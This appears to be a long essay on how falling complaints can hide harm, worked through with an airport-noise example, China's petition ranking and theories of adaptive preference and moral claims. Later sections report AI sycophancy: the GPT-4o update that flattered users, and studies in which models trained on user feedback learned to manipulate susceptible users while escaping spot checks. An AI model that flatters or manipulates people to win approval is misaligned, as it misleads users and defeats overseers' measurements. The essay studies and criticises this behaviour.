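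Thomas and colleagues suggest that mass latent radicalism may explain uprisings that seem to come from nowhere, such as the one in Cairo's Tahrir Square. Their results show how a quiet and radical population could form. However, they didn't simulate an event that could set off an uprising, so a later model would need to test the hypothesis that such a population would revolt.

### One number for friction

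Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, proposed a much more general approach, which was to predict resistance in groups of software agents, markets and governments with the same formula. It is a working paper by a single author, and its January and August versions make very different claims. The January version starts from an axiom that "actions affecting agents require authorization from those agents in proportion to stakes". It then proposes an index of friction, meaning the resistance that arises when the people who make a decision aren't the people who live with it:

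F = σ(1 + ε) / (1 + α)

The stake σ is how much the decision could affect people. The alignment α measures how closely the decision-maker's aims match theirs, from −1 for opposite aims to 1 for a perfect match. Finally, ε is the share of information about their preferences that does not reach the decision-maker.

Suppose the stake at an airport is 10, the airport's aims are unrelated to the residents' (α = 0), and half the information about the residents' preferences is lost (ε = 0.5). Friction is then 10 × 1.5 / 1 = 15. A perfect survey of residents would lower ε to 0 and friction to 10. Raising α to 0.5 instead would also lower friction to 10. With both perfect alignment and perfect information, friction would still be 5. As α approaches −1, friction grows without limit.

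The formula usefully separates ignorance of what people want from opposition to it. A survey won't help much if the airport already knows what residents want and intends to do the opposite. But alignment is a correlation, so a given rise in it lowers F by the same amount whether the airport has begun to value quiet or residents have given up on it.

In *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, Farzulla (2026) added the claim that arrangements with less friction tend to last longer. In the accompanying model, an institution's chance of survival is its legitimacy divided by 1 + F, where legitimacy is a number between 0 and 1 that roughly measures how closely people's say in decisions matches their stakes.

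In a toy example, Farzulla gives autocracies a legitimacy of 0.3 and friction of 0.8, so their survival score is 0.3/1.8, or 0.17. Democracies get a legitimacy of 0.8 and friction of 0.2, so their score is 0.67. Multiplying these scores by the institutions' resources, 1.5 for autocracies and 0.8 for democracies, gives 0.25 and 0.53. If institutions can't change type, democracies eventually take over completely.

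These numbers are assumptions, so the example can't show that democracies last longer. If autocracies had resources of more than 3.2 instead of 1.5, they would take over. A simulation that Farzulla cites as further support has a similar weakness. Friction was lowest when people's influence was proportional to their stakes, but the simulation calculated friction from the gap between influence and stakes.

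Long-lived autocracies are an obvious problem for the theory. Farzulla argued that repression hides their "latent" friction and that they are more likely to collapse suddenly. If the toy autocracy can no longer suppress dissent, its friction rises from 0.8 to 2 and its overall score drops from 0.25 to 0.15.

Hidden friction resembles the quiet radicals in Thomas and colleagues' simulation, but it could make the theory impossible to disprove, because someone could always explain a stable autocracy by saying that its friction is hidden. Farzulla suggested ways to measure hidden friction independently, such as the gap between what people say in private and in public, or how much a government spends on suppression. Researchers would have to take those measurements before the collapse they are supposed to predict.

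In the paper, Farzulla also tried to connect friction to what people ought to do, arguing that if people want less friction, they have a reason to adopt policies that reduce it. Farzulla acknowledged that this is no argument for overriding anyone's rights in order to reduce friction, and that somebody still has to decide whose friction counts.

### What the revised version gave up

The revised version of *The Axiom of Consent*, from August 2026, separates four things that the earlier version had tied closely together. At the airport, they are:

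- control, which belongs to whoever actually sets the flight schedule;
- authorisation, which depends on whether the affected households agreed to let them set it;
- the friction index F, which a modeller calculates;
- the outcome, such as protests, delays or people moving away.

None of these establishes any of the others. A kind airport manager could share the residents' aims without asking their permission, which would be high alignment without authorisation. Residents could also authorise a schedule that proves very hard to run. A lack of protest on the access road doesn't show that anyone agreed to anything, because people may be afraid to protest or unable to move away. Farzulla now warns against rescuing the theory in such cases by assuming that enough hidden resistance must exist.

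The revised paper also no longer claims that the formula follows from the axiom. Farzulla calls it an ansatz, a form chosen because it behaves plausibly. The minimum of σ/2 and the limitless growth near α = −1 come from that choice, and nobody had observed either.

A companion study tested the formula on computer programs that learned to manage resources together. Each program had a target level for each resource and lost reward as the actual level moved away from it. Suppose two programs share one resource, and each loses the square of the distance between the actual level and its target. At a level of 5, each loses 1 if their targets are 4 and 6, but 9 if their targets are 2 and 8. Programs with similar targets can therefore do better simply because one level can be close to both targets.

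Farzulla varied how similar the programs' targets were and how noisy their observations were, and measured how far their rewards fell short of the ideal. Similar targets helped when the programs shared resources. When each program had its own copy of the resources, similar targets would not be expected to help programs that learned independently, since no other program's target affected them. This counts against a law linking alignment to friction in every setting.

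The formula as a whole fitted the results poorly, and a model that estimated the effects of the components separately fitted them better. The formula also implies that losing information matters less when aims are aligned. For example, if σ is 10, raising ε from 0 to 1 adds 10 to friction when α is 0, but only 5 when α is 1. In the simulations, however, noise became more harmful as targets became more similar.

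An earlier analysis suggested squaring α, but Farzulla withdrew it after finding that the settings labelled as aligned and opposed produced correlations of the same size. Stakes also appeared to matter most, partly because multiplying the programs' rewards by a number called the stake automatically multiplied their losses too.

These tests were exploratory, and they used similar targets as a proxy for alignment and noisy observations as a proxy for lost information. They are evidence against the index in the kind of system Farzulla studied, but they don't show whether a better measure of alignment would predict protests at an airport. They don't test the axiom either, because nobody asked the programs to authorise anything. To Farzulla's credit, the revised paper reports these results as failures and now claims that low-friction arrangements prevail only under a long list of assumptions.

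### Recording who agreed to what

Without the index, the most useful part of the revised paper for an airport is Farzulla's proposed register of consent. It has a row for each stage of a decision: setting the agenda, drawing up the options, choosing one, carrying it out, monitoring the results, hearing appeals and revising the decision. Each row lists who controls that stage, who is affected, what they agreed to, how long the agreement lasts and what happens if they refuse or someone breaks it.

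Suppose an airport asks residents to choose between ten and fifteen night flights, and they vote for ten. They have authorised the choice of ten over fifteen, but not the airport's earlier decision to leave five off the list of options. If the airport later runs twelve, it can't use the vote to justify that. A simulation with a single legitimacy score might show only that legitimacy had fallen. The register would show whether residents objected to the list, the number of flights or the broken agreement, each of which calls for a different remedy.

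The register also needs a rule for how much agreement is enough. Farzulla's strict rule is unanimity, which gives a veto to every household with a stake. A looser rule requires the households that agree to hold a set share of the stakes. The ten households under the flight path hold 55 per cent of the stakes, because they bear that share of the discomfort. If they refuse an extra flight and the other ninety agree, the flight has the support of 90 per cent of households but only 45 per cent of the stakes. It would pass an ordinary vote but fail a rule requiring half the stakes.

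This protects a heavily affected minority better than an ordinary vote does, but it depends on measuring the stakes and gives people a reason to exaggerate them. The ten could also approve a flight that the other ninety all opposed.

The level of support can also depend on how the airport counts silence. Suppose the ninety agree, five of the households under the flight path refuse and the other five never reply. Support is 72.5 per cent of the stakes if silence counts as agreement, and 45 per cent if it counts as refusal. Farzulla recommends reporting both figures and saying that the result is uncertain. Under the unanimity rule, the five refusals would be enough to reject the flight however silence is counted.

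## Ways to lower complaints without removing their cause

An airport that counts silence as agreement benefits whenever a household stops complaining, whatever the cause. Complaints can fall for five kinds of reasons, and only the first involves less noise.

| Way | What the airport does | What changes for residents |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the cause | Runs fewer flights or buys quieter aircraft | They hear less noise |
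| Compensating | Pays each household for what it loses | They hear the same noise and have more money |
| Making complaint harder | Replaces the phone line with a long form | They hear the same noise and give up complaining |
| Moving or excluding complainers | Buys the nearest houses, or ignores complaints from beyond a line on a map | Some leave, and others no longer count |
| Changing what people want or expect | Persuades residents that ten flights a night is normal | They hear the same noise and may or may not mind it less |

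Suppose the airport can't observe discomfort and uses complaints as a proxy. Until now complaints have matched discomfort exactly, at 10 units per flight. The airport can spend 40 units on a complaints procedure so tiresome that nobody finishes it. Measured discomfort then drops to zero, so the solver chooses 20 flights and calculates a net value of 200 − 40 = 160. The households still lose 200, so the true value is −40. Ten flights, the best choice when discomfort is measured correctly, would have been worth 50.

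Without complaints, the reported value rises from 50 to 200, so the solver would choose the procedure at any price below 150, not just at 40. But twenty flights harm the households exactly as much as they benefit the airport, so the true value is always a loss equal to the price of the procedure.

Suppose the airport could instead spend the 40 units on quieter aircraft that halve the discomfort from each flight. The best number of flights would be fifteen, and the real net value would be 112.5 − 40 = 72.5. A solver that measures discomfort by complaints would still choose the form, because it would calculate the form's net value as 160.

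Compensation only moves money from the airport to the households, so it leaves the total unchanged. But an airport that has to pay 10 for each flight has its own reason to stop at ten flights.

Moving people is harder to judge. If the ten households under the flight path leave, discomfort per flight falls to 4.5, and fifteen flights have a net value of 120. That is an improvement on 50 only if each household loses less than 7 units by leaving. The loss may be almost nothing for a tenant who was about to move anyway, and far more than 7 for someone whose whole family lives on the same street. A voluntary sale is some evidence that the price covered the loss. If the airport forces people out and they lose more than 7 units each, the mistake won't appear in the model, because it has no term for people who have left.

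Real cases are often mixed. AviationPros' *Aircraft Noise Complaints* (2016), an article for the airport industry, describes a change in Australia, where public reports began counting the people who raised each issue instead of every contact. The number of contacts fell by 80 per cent. The reform was sensible because the old monthly totals had encouraged people to call repeatedly to get their area to the top of the list. But anyone who used the number of contacts to measure noise would have concluded that Australian airports had become much quieter.

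The article also advises airports to help residents form realistic expectations and to "say 'no' well" when nothing can be done. An honest refusal is better than false hope, and it may reduce annoyance without changing any flights. The problem is that the airport usually decides which expectations are realistic.

### Ranking officials by petitions

The Chinese government ran something close to the airport's experiment on a national scale. People who can't get redress from local officials can petition a higher office, and many do so in Beijing. From late 2004, a central committee ranked the provinces every month by how many of their residents had petitioned there in "non-normal" ways, such as kneeling in groups in Tiananmen Square or pretending to storm the gates of government buildings.

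*Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien, 2012) reconstructs what happened from official documents and interviews with 30 petitioners and six police officers and local officials. Most provinces began ranking their own prefectures, which passed the pressure on to the counties. By 2006, officials who failed to contain petitioning faced penalties ranging from a lost bonus to dismissal and prosecution.

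Some county leaders improved their figures by settling disputes, but settling could be expensive. A man in Jilin province wanted a city to refund 20,000 yuan of retirement insurance that his mother had been misled into buying. The city admitted that his demand was not unreasonable but refused, because tens of thousands of other retired workers could have asked for the same. Settling a case could also expose a colleague. In Guizhou, a farmer's son died after a beating in custody. A police chief told the farmer that he couldn't win, because more than a hundred officials would have to lose their jobs.

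Stopping petitioners was often cheaper for local governments in China than resolving their complaints. Some had police watch petitioners' homes, check passengers at railway and bus stations, and track down anyone who reached Beijing. Officials known as retrievers seized people outside the petition office and held them in "black jails", often the basements of buildings that provincial or county governments kept in the capital. Local authorities sent some of the most persistent petitioners to mental hospitals or labour camps.

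When all this failed, officials bribed staff to delete the petition from the computer. They also paid Beijing police to hand over detained petitioners without registering them. Police officers said these payments ranged from 2,000 to 40,000 yuan per petitioner. Two county officials said that deleting a registration cost money, but not deleting it "produces a political loss".

Between 2004 and the end of 2008, the number of petitioners living in Beijing fell by about two thirds, according to police and long-time petitioners. The ranking doesn't explain all of the fall, since local officials were already intercepting petitioners in the 1990s, and in 2007 the authorities demolished the main settlement where petitioners lived. But the ranking gave every level of government a reason to care about the count, and the deleted registrations are hard to explain without it.

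The count also gave some people undeserved leverage over officials. One former soldier, who had injured himself falling off a roof while spying on women in a shower, threatened to go to Beijing whenever he needed money. A county party secretary accepted an official estimate that 80 per cent of petitioners were reasonable, but complained that he had no policy for the rest, who counted the same towards his target.

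The State Bureau of Letters and Visits, which receives petitions in Beijing, reportedly stopped issuing the ranking in March 2013. Dui Hua, an American human rights group, translated a newspaper column by Yao Wenhui, who wrote that superiors had been judging officials by how many petitioners they "resolve" instead of how many problems. Yao was responding to a plan by Hefei, a provincial capital, to start its own monthly ranking. The leaders of the two worst districts would be invited to "tea", a euphemism for a disciplinary meeting, and could lose their posts after three months at the top of the list. Yao added that officials would have reasons to intercept petitioners even without a ranking, since many petitions are about the officials themselves.

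Mai reports in *Fewer Chinese citizens filing petitions against authorities* that petitions later fell by a quarter from their 2013 level. The fall followed both a campaign to send disputes to the courts and a crackdown on rights lawyers, and an expert warned that the figures might be incomplete. The political scientists Cai and Chen argue that under Xi Jinping the central government has signalled that it will tolerate coercion by local governments. Fewer petitions may therefore mean that the courts settled more disputes or that more people were afraid to petition, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

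### Why a ruler might want some protest

The silence was also a problem for the central government, which had long used petitions to find out what local officials were doing. The ranking gave those officials an incentive to hide their conduct.

In *Regularizing Rioting*, Lorentzen (2013) uses a mathematical model to argue that even a self-interested authoritarian regime can gain by tolerating some protest. Such a regime has no competitive elections or free press to reveal which groups are dangerously discontented. Small protests about narrow economic grievances can show it this and help it monitor local officials.

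Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regime rules many towns and one in five is close to revolt, but the regime doesn't know which. A revolt would do it 100 units of harm, and a concession that prevents one would do it 20. If it does nothing, the average harm is 20 units per town. If it makes concessions everywhere, the average is also 20. Now suppose it lets people protest. Holding back the police does it 2 units of harm per town, and each protest does it 5. The protests show the regime which towns are close to revolt, so it makes concessions only there, and the average harm falls to 2 + 0.2 × (5 + 20) = 7 units per town.

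If fewer than about 3 per cent of towns were close to revolt, the regime would do better to ignore the problem. If more than 72 per cent were, it would do better to make concessions everywhere without waiting for protests. This fits Lorentzen's conclusion that protest should be most frequent where discontent is neither very high nor very low, so a rise in protests needn't mean that discontent has grown or that the regime is weak.

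Protests also show a government which towns are angry only if protesting carries some risk, but not too much. If it carried no risk, contented towns would protest to get concessions, and if it were too dangerous, angry towns would stay at home until they revolted. A county official who locks up petitioners makes protesting more dangerous for everyone, so his superiors lose this information while he gets a better ranking.

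Lorentzen's argument gives an airport's owners a reason to distrust a complaints department that they reward for low numbers, since they may one day face a blockade or a curfew that they couldn't have predicted from its figures. The argument doesn't give a regime any reason to allow protests that aim to remove it.

### Estimating what nobody reported

People also stay silent even when nobody stops them from complaining. Cities in North America rely on residents to report fallen trees and potholes. If one neighbourhood sends in few reports, the city can't tell from the count alone whether the neighbourhood has few problems or its residents rarely report them.

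Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports to separate how often problems occur from how readily people report them. The first report shows that a problem exists. Any further reports before an inspector arrives show how readily people in that place report it.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each report ten fallen branches, and an inspector reaches every branch five days after the first report. Each neighbourhood's waits total 50 days, during which other residents make 20 further reports in the first neighbourhood and 5 in the second, or 0.4 and 0.1 reports per branch per day. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the average time before the first report is one divided by that rate. So a branch lies unreported for an average of about two and a half days in the first neighbourhood and ten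 days in the second.

The same assumptions give an estimate of how many problems went unreported. If a branch would otherwise lie there for ten days before a neighbour dragged it away, the chance that nobody reports it is exp(−0.4 × 10), or 2 per cent, in the first neighbourhood and exp(−0.1 × 10), or 37 per cent, in the second. Ten reported branches therefore suggest a total of about ten in the first neighbourhood and about sixteen in the second.

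Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. They removed repeat reports by the same person and accounted for the type of problem and how dangerous an inspector judged it to be. The estimated delay before someone reported a hazardous tree was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others. Places with more graduates, higher incomes and more white residents reported faster, and crowding didn't explain the difference. A study of more than 900,000 reports in Chicago also found large gaps between neighbourhoods, but only some of the same social patterns.

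The city then added further delays. The most dangerous tree problems typically took about two days from appearance to repair in Manhattan and fourteen in Queens. Even if the department answered every report in the order it arrived and no official favoured Manhattan, it would still reach Queens later. Liu and colleagues propose measuring delays from the estimated start of a problem instead of the first report, and sending inspectors to places where people seldom report problems, without waiting for a report. New York's parks department, where Bhandaram works, was considering both.

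An airport could try this method with aircraft noise. Hundreds of households hear the same flight, so their complaints about it count as duplicates. But unlike a fallen tree, which is equally dangerous to everyone who walks past, a flight may wake one household and not its neighbours. A low complaint rate could therefore mean that the noise rarely bothers people or that they rarely report it when it does, and duplicates alone can't show which. The method also fails if callers influence one another. A campaign asking everyone to complain about the same flight would make an area's residents seem unusually willing to report noise.

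### When people stop wanting what they can't have

Some people don't complain because they have stopped minding. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when they change because the options have changed, without the person noticing. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might.

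Amartya Sen thought adaptation was a reason not to measure welfare by satisfaction. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop hoping for more. One of his examples was a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were one of the most deprived groups in India.

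Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who spent years carrying bricks at a kiln for less than the men earned and with no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because she saw this as the way things were. Nussbaum concluded that governments should look at whether people are satisfied and also at what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health.

One objection is that circumstances form everyone's preferences. A woman may love silence because she grew up on a farm, and nobody thinks that makes her preference suspect. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that people often have good reason to act on preferences that have adapted to their circumstances. A resident who gives up her garden because of the noise may come to enjoy pottery in the cellar more than she ever enjoyed the garden, and it would be strange to tell her that this pleasure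 doesn't count.

The objection shows that a preference isn't faulty just because circumstances shaped it, but not that all reports of contentment are equally good evidence. Suppose that after living with ten flights, the hundred households start reporting 5 units of discomfort per flight instead of 10, and the airport increases the flights to fifteen. The households would give the same answers whether they had adapted or only given up. If the flights really do bother them half as much, the net value is 112.5. If the flights bother them as much as before, it is 37.5, which is less than it was with ten flights.

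The airport could stop night flights for a month and see whether people's old dislike returns when the flights resume. It could also measure something that doesn't depend on their attitude, such as how often they wake. Neither check is conclusive, since people may miss the quiet month partly because it was a novelty, and someone who sleeps well may still hate the noise.

The opposite danger is that an official can overrule anyone who disagrees with him by calling their contentment "adaptive", just as an economist can by calling every inconvenient choice a mistake. Nussbaum tried to avoid this by asking governments to make good health and other capabilities available without forcing anyone to use them. That is easier with schools than with night flights, because households under the same flight path can't choose individually between quiet nights and night flights.

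### Preferences that the optimiser can move

So far the residents have adapted by themselves, but an optimiser can also act to change them. Carroll and colleagues describe this formally by extending the standard model of how an AI system makes a sequence of decisions, in which each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward from a fixed function. Their version adds θ, which stands for everything about a person that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each action now changes both the world and θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same event can receive different scores.

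A problem is "normatively ambiguous" in their terms if no plan is best under every reward function the person could come to have. A publicity campaign at the airport can produce this ambiguity. If it lowered the households' discomfort from 10 units per flight to 4, the best number of flights would then be sixteen.

| Plan | Net value by residents' earlier preferences | Net value by their later preferences |
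|---|---|---|
| Ten flights, no campaign | 50 | 110 |
| Campaign, then sixteen flights | 32 | 128 |

Residents as they are now would reject the campaign, and residents as they would become would be glad of it.

The airport might try to be fair by judging each year according to the preferences people have that year. Suppose the campaign takes a year and costs 200. From the second year on, it raises the net value from 50 to 128, a gain of 78 a year, so the total gain exceeds the cost if the airport plans at least four years ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the average score after the change is higher than any plan could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

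Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead will show people clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust it loses later.

Using people's earlier preferences rules out the campaign but also holds them to views they may have good reason to abandon. If a man enjoys unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns what he likes, the chatbot will keep encouraging them. Serving earlier preferences can even require a system to influence people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

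Final preferences are an even worse safeguard. If only they count, the system can do anything to a person as long as she approves at the end. Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, initially hated the idea. Yet judged by his final preferences, converting him is best even if the system has only one step in which to do it.

Each of these choices prioritises one version of a person over another. The formal model can't determine which version should have priority, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. If the example were about piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, Bob might score the first lesson at −100 because it is dull and humiliating, and later ones at +100 because he has come to love playing. Most people would say that a teacher who got him through the first lesson had done him a favour.

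### Assistants trained on approval

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is a small complaint, and developers can train a model to receive fewer of them. Both better answers and flattery will reduce the number. Carroll and colleagues point out that the usual training from human feedback resembles using final preferences, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

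On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off.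 OpenAI relied on the users' approval and launched the update.

The company later called this "the wrong call". Its account is unusually frank, but it is self-reported and doesn't measure how much each change contributed. It is also unclear whether the update changed what users wanted or only gave them more of something they already liked.

Experiments give better evidence of an effect on people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. It also describes two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disagreed more readily. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and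 less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

A developer who looked only at these ratings would choose the sycophantic model. The ratings also leave out the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology and cannot rate the response.

In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe three experiments with 3,285 people. Short political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged those views had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the challenging ones biased, so asking users whether a chatbot is manipulating them wouldn't reveal the problem.

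These conversations were brief, and both studies measured what people said they believed or intended, so they don't show whether the changes last or affect what people do. The sycophantic chatbots also hadn't learned to flatter by trial and error during the experiments. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models to win the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were susceptible. When only 2 per cent were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out and behaved well with most of the others. Such manipulation could easily go unnoticed in an average satisfaction score or a spot check of a few dozen conversations.

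### Measuring harm separately

The simplest remedy is to measure harm in a way the optimiser can't influence. The airport could pay an outside body to survey a random sample of residents and record how often they wake. If the objective used only this measure, spending 40 units on the complaints form would gain nothing, so the optimal plan wouldn't include it.

Mixing the two measures gives people only limited protection. Suppose the airport gives complaints and the independent measure equal weight. If it buys the form, measured discomfort falls from 10 to 5 per flight, and the reported value is 112.5 − 40 = 72.5, compared with 50 without the form. In this example, the form stops being worthwhile only when the independent measure has about two thirds of the weight.

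An independent measure also detects only what somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's release tests, for example, didn't cover sycophancy. The company has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is an impression and the user tests look good. In optimisation terms, this moves good behaviour from the objective to the constraints, but staff will still have to decide when an impression is serious enough to block a launch.

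### Auditing silence

Whenever complaints fall, an inspector from outside the complaints department could find out why. She could check the flight records to see whether the airport removed the cause, and its accounts to see whether it paid anyone. She could file a few complaints herself to see how long the form takes and whether they appear in the total. She could also check whether past complainers have moved away, and ask a sample of those who stopped complaining whether they are satisfied or have given up.

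Such an audit would have caught the deleted petitions in Beijing if the auditors had been independent of everyone the count could embarrass. That independence is difficult to secure when officials can bribe the people who keep the records. Answering honestly is also risky for the people being asked. Someone just out of a black jail has good reason to tell a stranger that she is satisfied, so auditors have to find out whether people are free to complain before they can learn much from the answers.

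Audits are also expensive, but an airport could start with the streets where complaints fell while the number of flights stayed the same or rose.

### Limiting influence

Neither remedy helps much if the campaign works and residents honestly report less discomfort. Carroll and colleagues consider two rules for such cases. One allows a system to act only in ways that let people's preferences develop as they would have without it. That rules out the airport's campaign, but it would also rule out a therapy chatbot that helped anyone change. In most of the examples they examined, the only plan this rule allowed was to do nothing.

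The other rule permits influence if every version of the person would think the plan at least as good as having no system. The airport's campaign fails because earlier residents value it at 32 and the existing ten flights at 50. Ten flights is already the best schedule by their standards, so no other schedule can pass. If the airport had started with five flights, both earlier and later residents would have accepted any number from five to fifteen. The rule therefore protects people from one kind of change, but its results depend heavily on the starting point.

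The airport could adopt a narrower limit that left it free to tell residents anything true about its aircraft but required it to choose its schedule using the discomfort measured before its campaign. A campaign would then bring it no extra flights. If residents changed their minds for their own reasons, the change would not count until an independent body measured their discomfort again, and that body would have to judge how much of any fall the airport had caused.

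## Protest as a claim that calls for an answer

An independent body could measure every household's discomfort perfectly and still have no answer for a resident who writes to the airport, "You promised no flights after eleven." The complaints department can add her letter to the discomfort score for her street, an analyst can treat it as evidence of what she wants and give late flights more weight, or someone can read it as an accusation that the airport has broken a promise.

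To find out whether the accusation is true, the airport has to check what it promised and when the aircraft landed, because her feelings alone can't establish that.

| What happened | Her discomfort | Her accusation |
|---|---|---|
| The airport made the promise, and a flight at 23:20 woke her | High | True |
| The airport made the promise, and she slept through the flight at 23:20 | None | True |
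| A flight at 23:20 woke her, but the airport had promised nothing | High | False |
| The airport made the promise, and the flight that woke her had diverted because a passenger was having a heart attack | High | True, but the airport has a good excuse |

A model that records only discomfort treats three of these cases as identical and leaves out the one in which she slept. Suppose two of the ten night flights land after eleven. If they were dropped, the airport would lose 22 and the households would gain 20, so the solver keeps both flights whether or not the airport made the promise.

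Making her feel better wouldn't answer her protest either. The airport could pay for a weekend in a quiet hotel, or persuade her that she had misremembered the promise. Either might reduce her discomfort to zero, but the airport would still have broken its word, and in the second case would also have lied to her. On the other hand, the airport could answer her fully by showing that the promise covered only the winter, and leave her as annoyed as before.

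Her letter is therefore a claim, meaning a demand addressed to someone who owes her a reason, a remedy or a defensible refusal. She can also give up the claim by telling the airport that she no longer minds late flights. A neighbour who never received the promise can't release the airport from it, even if the flights bother him more.

### Reasoning with people and managing them

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, describes two attitudes that the airport could take towards her. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson's explanation is that we demand some goodwill or regard from other people, and resent them when they don't show it. This fits well with Maris's finding that students were more annoyed by a noise after an experimenter ignored their choice.

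People who cause an injury can offer excuses such as "I didn't know" or "they left me no alternative". In doing so, they accept the demand for goodwill and maintain that they met it. Someone who offers an excuse such as "he's only a child" is instead asking us to stop making that demand of him. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see him as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". We can pity him, fear him and even negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to reason with him.

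If the airport tells the resident about the heart attack, it is offering an excuse of the first kind and treating her as someone entitled to an explanation. If it instead looks up which phrases calm callers like her, it is managing her. The letter could be word for word the same in both cases, but in the second the airport would have sent whatever calmed her, whether or not it was true.

Strawson also points out that we feel indignation on behalf of others, because we demand goodwill for them as well as for ourselves. This can explain why the protester who can't hear any aircraft from home is indignant. The noise causes her no discomfort, so she has no term in the objective, but she can rightly accuse the airport of breaking its promise to the people under the flight path.

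Strawson's lecture was about whether blame would survive the discovery that everything we do has prior causes, and had little to do with planners. He thought people couldn't keep up the objective attitude towards normal adults for long. The staff of a complaints department may find it easier, because they never have to meet the people they are managing.

### Having the authority to demand something

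If someone is standing on your foot, you can give him two different reasons to move. Darwall (2007) uses this example in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* to separate a bad state of affairs from a demand. You could get him to see that you are in pain and that pain is bad. This is a reason for anyone who can help, and he happens to be best placed to do so. You wouldn't have to speak, because a grimace might be enough.

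Or you could demand that he get off. He can accept this second reason only if he accepts your authority to demand it, and he then has to accept that you may complain if he stays where he is. Darwall calls reasons of this sort second-personal. Someone who receives a valid demand is answerable to the person who made it, and owes her at least some consideration even if he doesn't comply. A review of *The Second-Person Standpoint*, the book behind this argument, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. The private's reason to do them comes from the sergeant's authority, and would be the same if the push-ups did him no good.

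A discomfort term in the objective works like the grimace. The airport could add the promise to the model as a constraint that forbids flights after eleven. That would produce the right schedule, but it would not give residents the authority to demand it. Darwall imagines a man who never steps on anyone's foot and puts this rule above every other consideration, but denies that anyone has the authority to hold him to it. He respects the rule without respecting the people whose feet he avoids. A curfew that exists only in the airport's software is much the same. If a planner deletes it, residents have no standing to object, to ask for compensation or to forgive the airport.

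Darwall also remarks that we don't respect the law in the way a boxer respects his opponent's left jab. A mining company that takes villagers seriously only because they can block its road respects them the way the boxer respects the jab.

Darwall defines four ideas in terms of one another: a valid claim, the authority to make it, responsibility to someone, and a second-personal reason. He argues that premises containing none of these ideas can't establish a conclusion that contains one. For example, if a flight causes 10 units of discomfort, it doesn't follow that anyone may demand its cancellation. That conclusion needs a further premise, that the residents have the authority to demand it. As Darwall acknowledges, a sceptic can accept all this and still deny that they have that authority, so the argument shows what a claim is but not that any particular claim is valid.

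*Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds a conflict between two of Darwall's main ideas: that a demand gives someone a reason he wouldn't otherwise have had, and that all moral obligations work this way. The airport example shows why this could be a problem. If the resident's letter created the obligation, the airport did nothing wrong to neighbours who never wrote, yet it seems to have bound itself to all of them when it made the promise. Korsgaard, in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, describes a demand as an attempt to give someone a reason, which on Darwall's account succeeds only if certain conditions hold, including that the speaker has the authority she claims. If the resident must already have that authority when she writes, her silent neighbours may have it too. An airport that breaks a promise to a whole street shouldn't conclude that it owes an explanation only to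 those who complained.

### Sources of information and informants

An airport can be interested in what residents reveal and still not listen to them. *Varieties of testimonial injustice* retells the philosopher Edward Craig's story of a simple community whose members need true beliefs about their surroundings and sometimes have to get them from people who are better placed. Craig suggested that we have the concept of knowledge because we need a way to pick out people worth asking. As Andow notes, calling someone a knower marks her as a good informant, which is more than a source of information. For example, a man's wet coat is a source of information about the weather, but he is an informant if he tells you that it's raining.

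Miranda Fricker used this distinction in 2007 to explain what is wrong with disbelieving people out of prejudice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* recounts one of her main examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge suspects Ripley was involved in her fiancé's disappearance because Ripley has rings her fiancé said he would never take off. The fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. He can see from her behaviour that she is upset, so she is a source of information to him, but he doesn't accept what she tells him.

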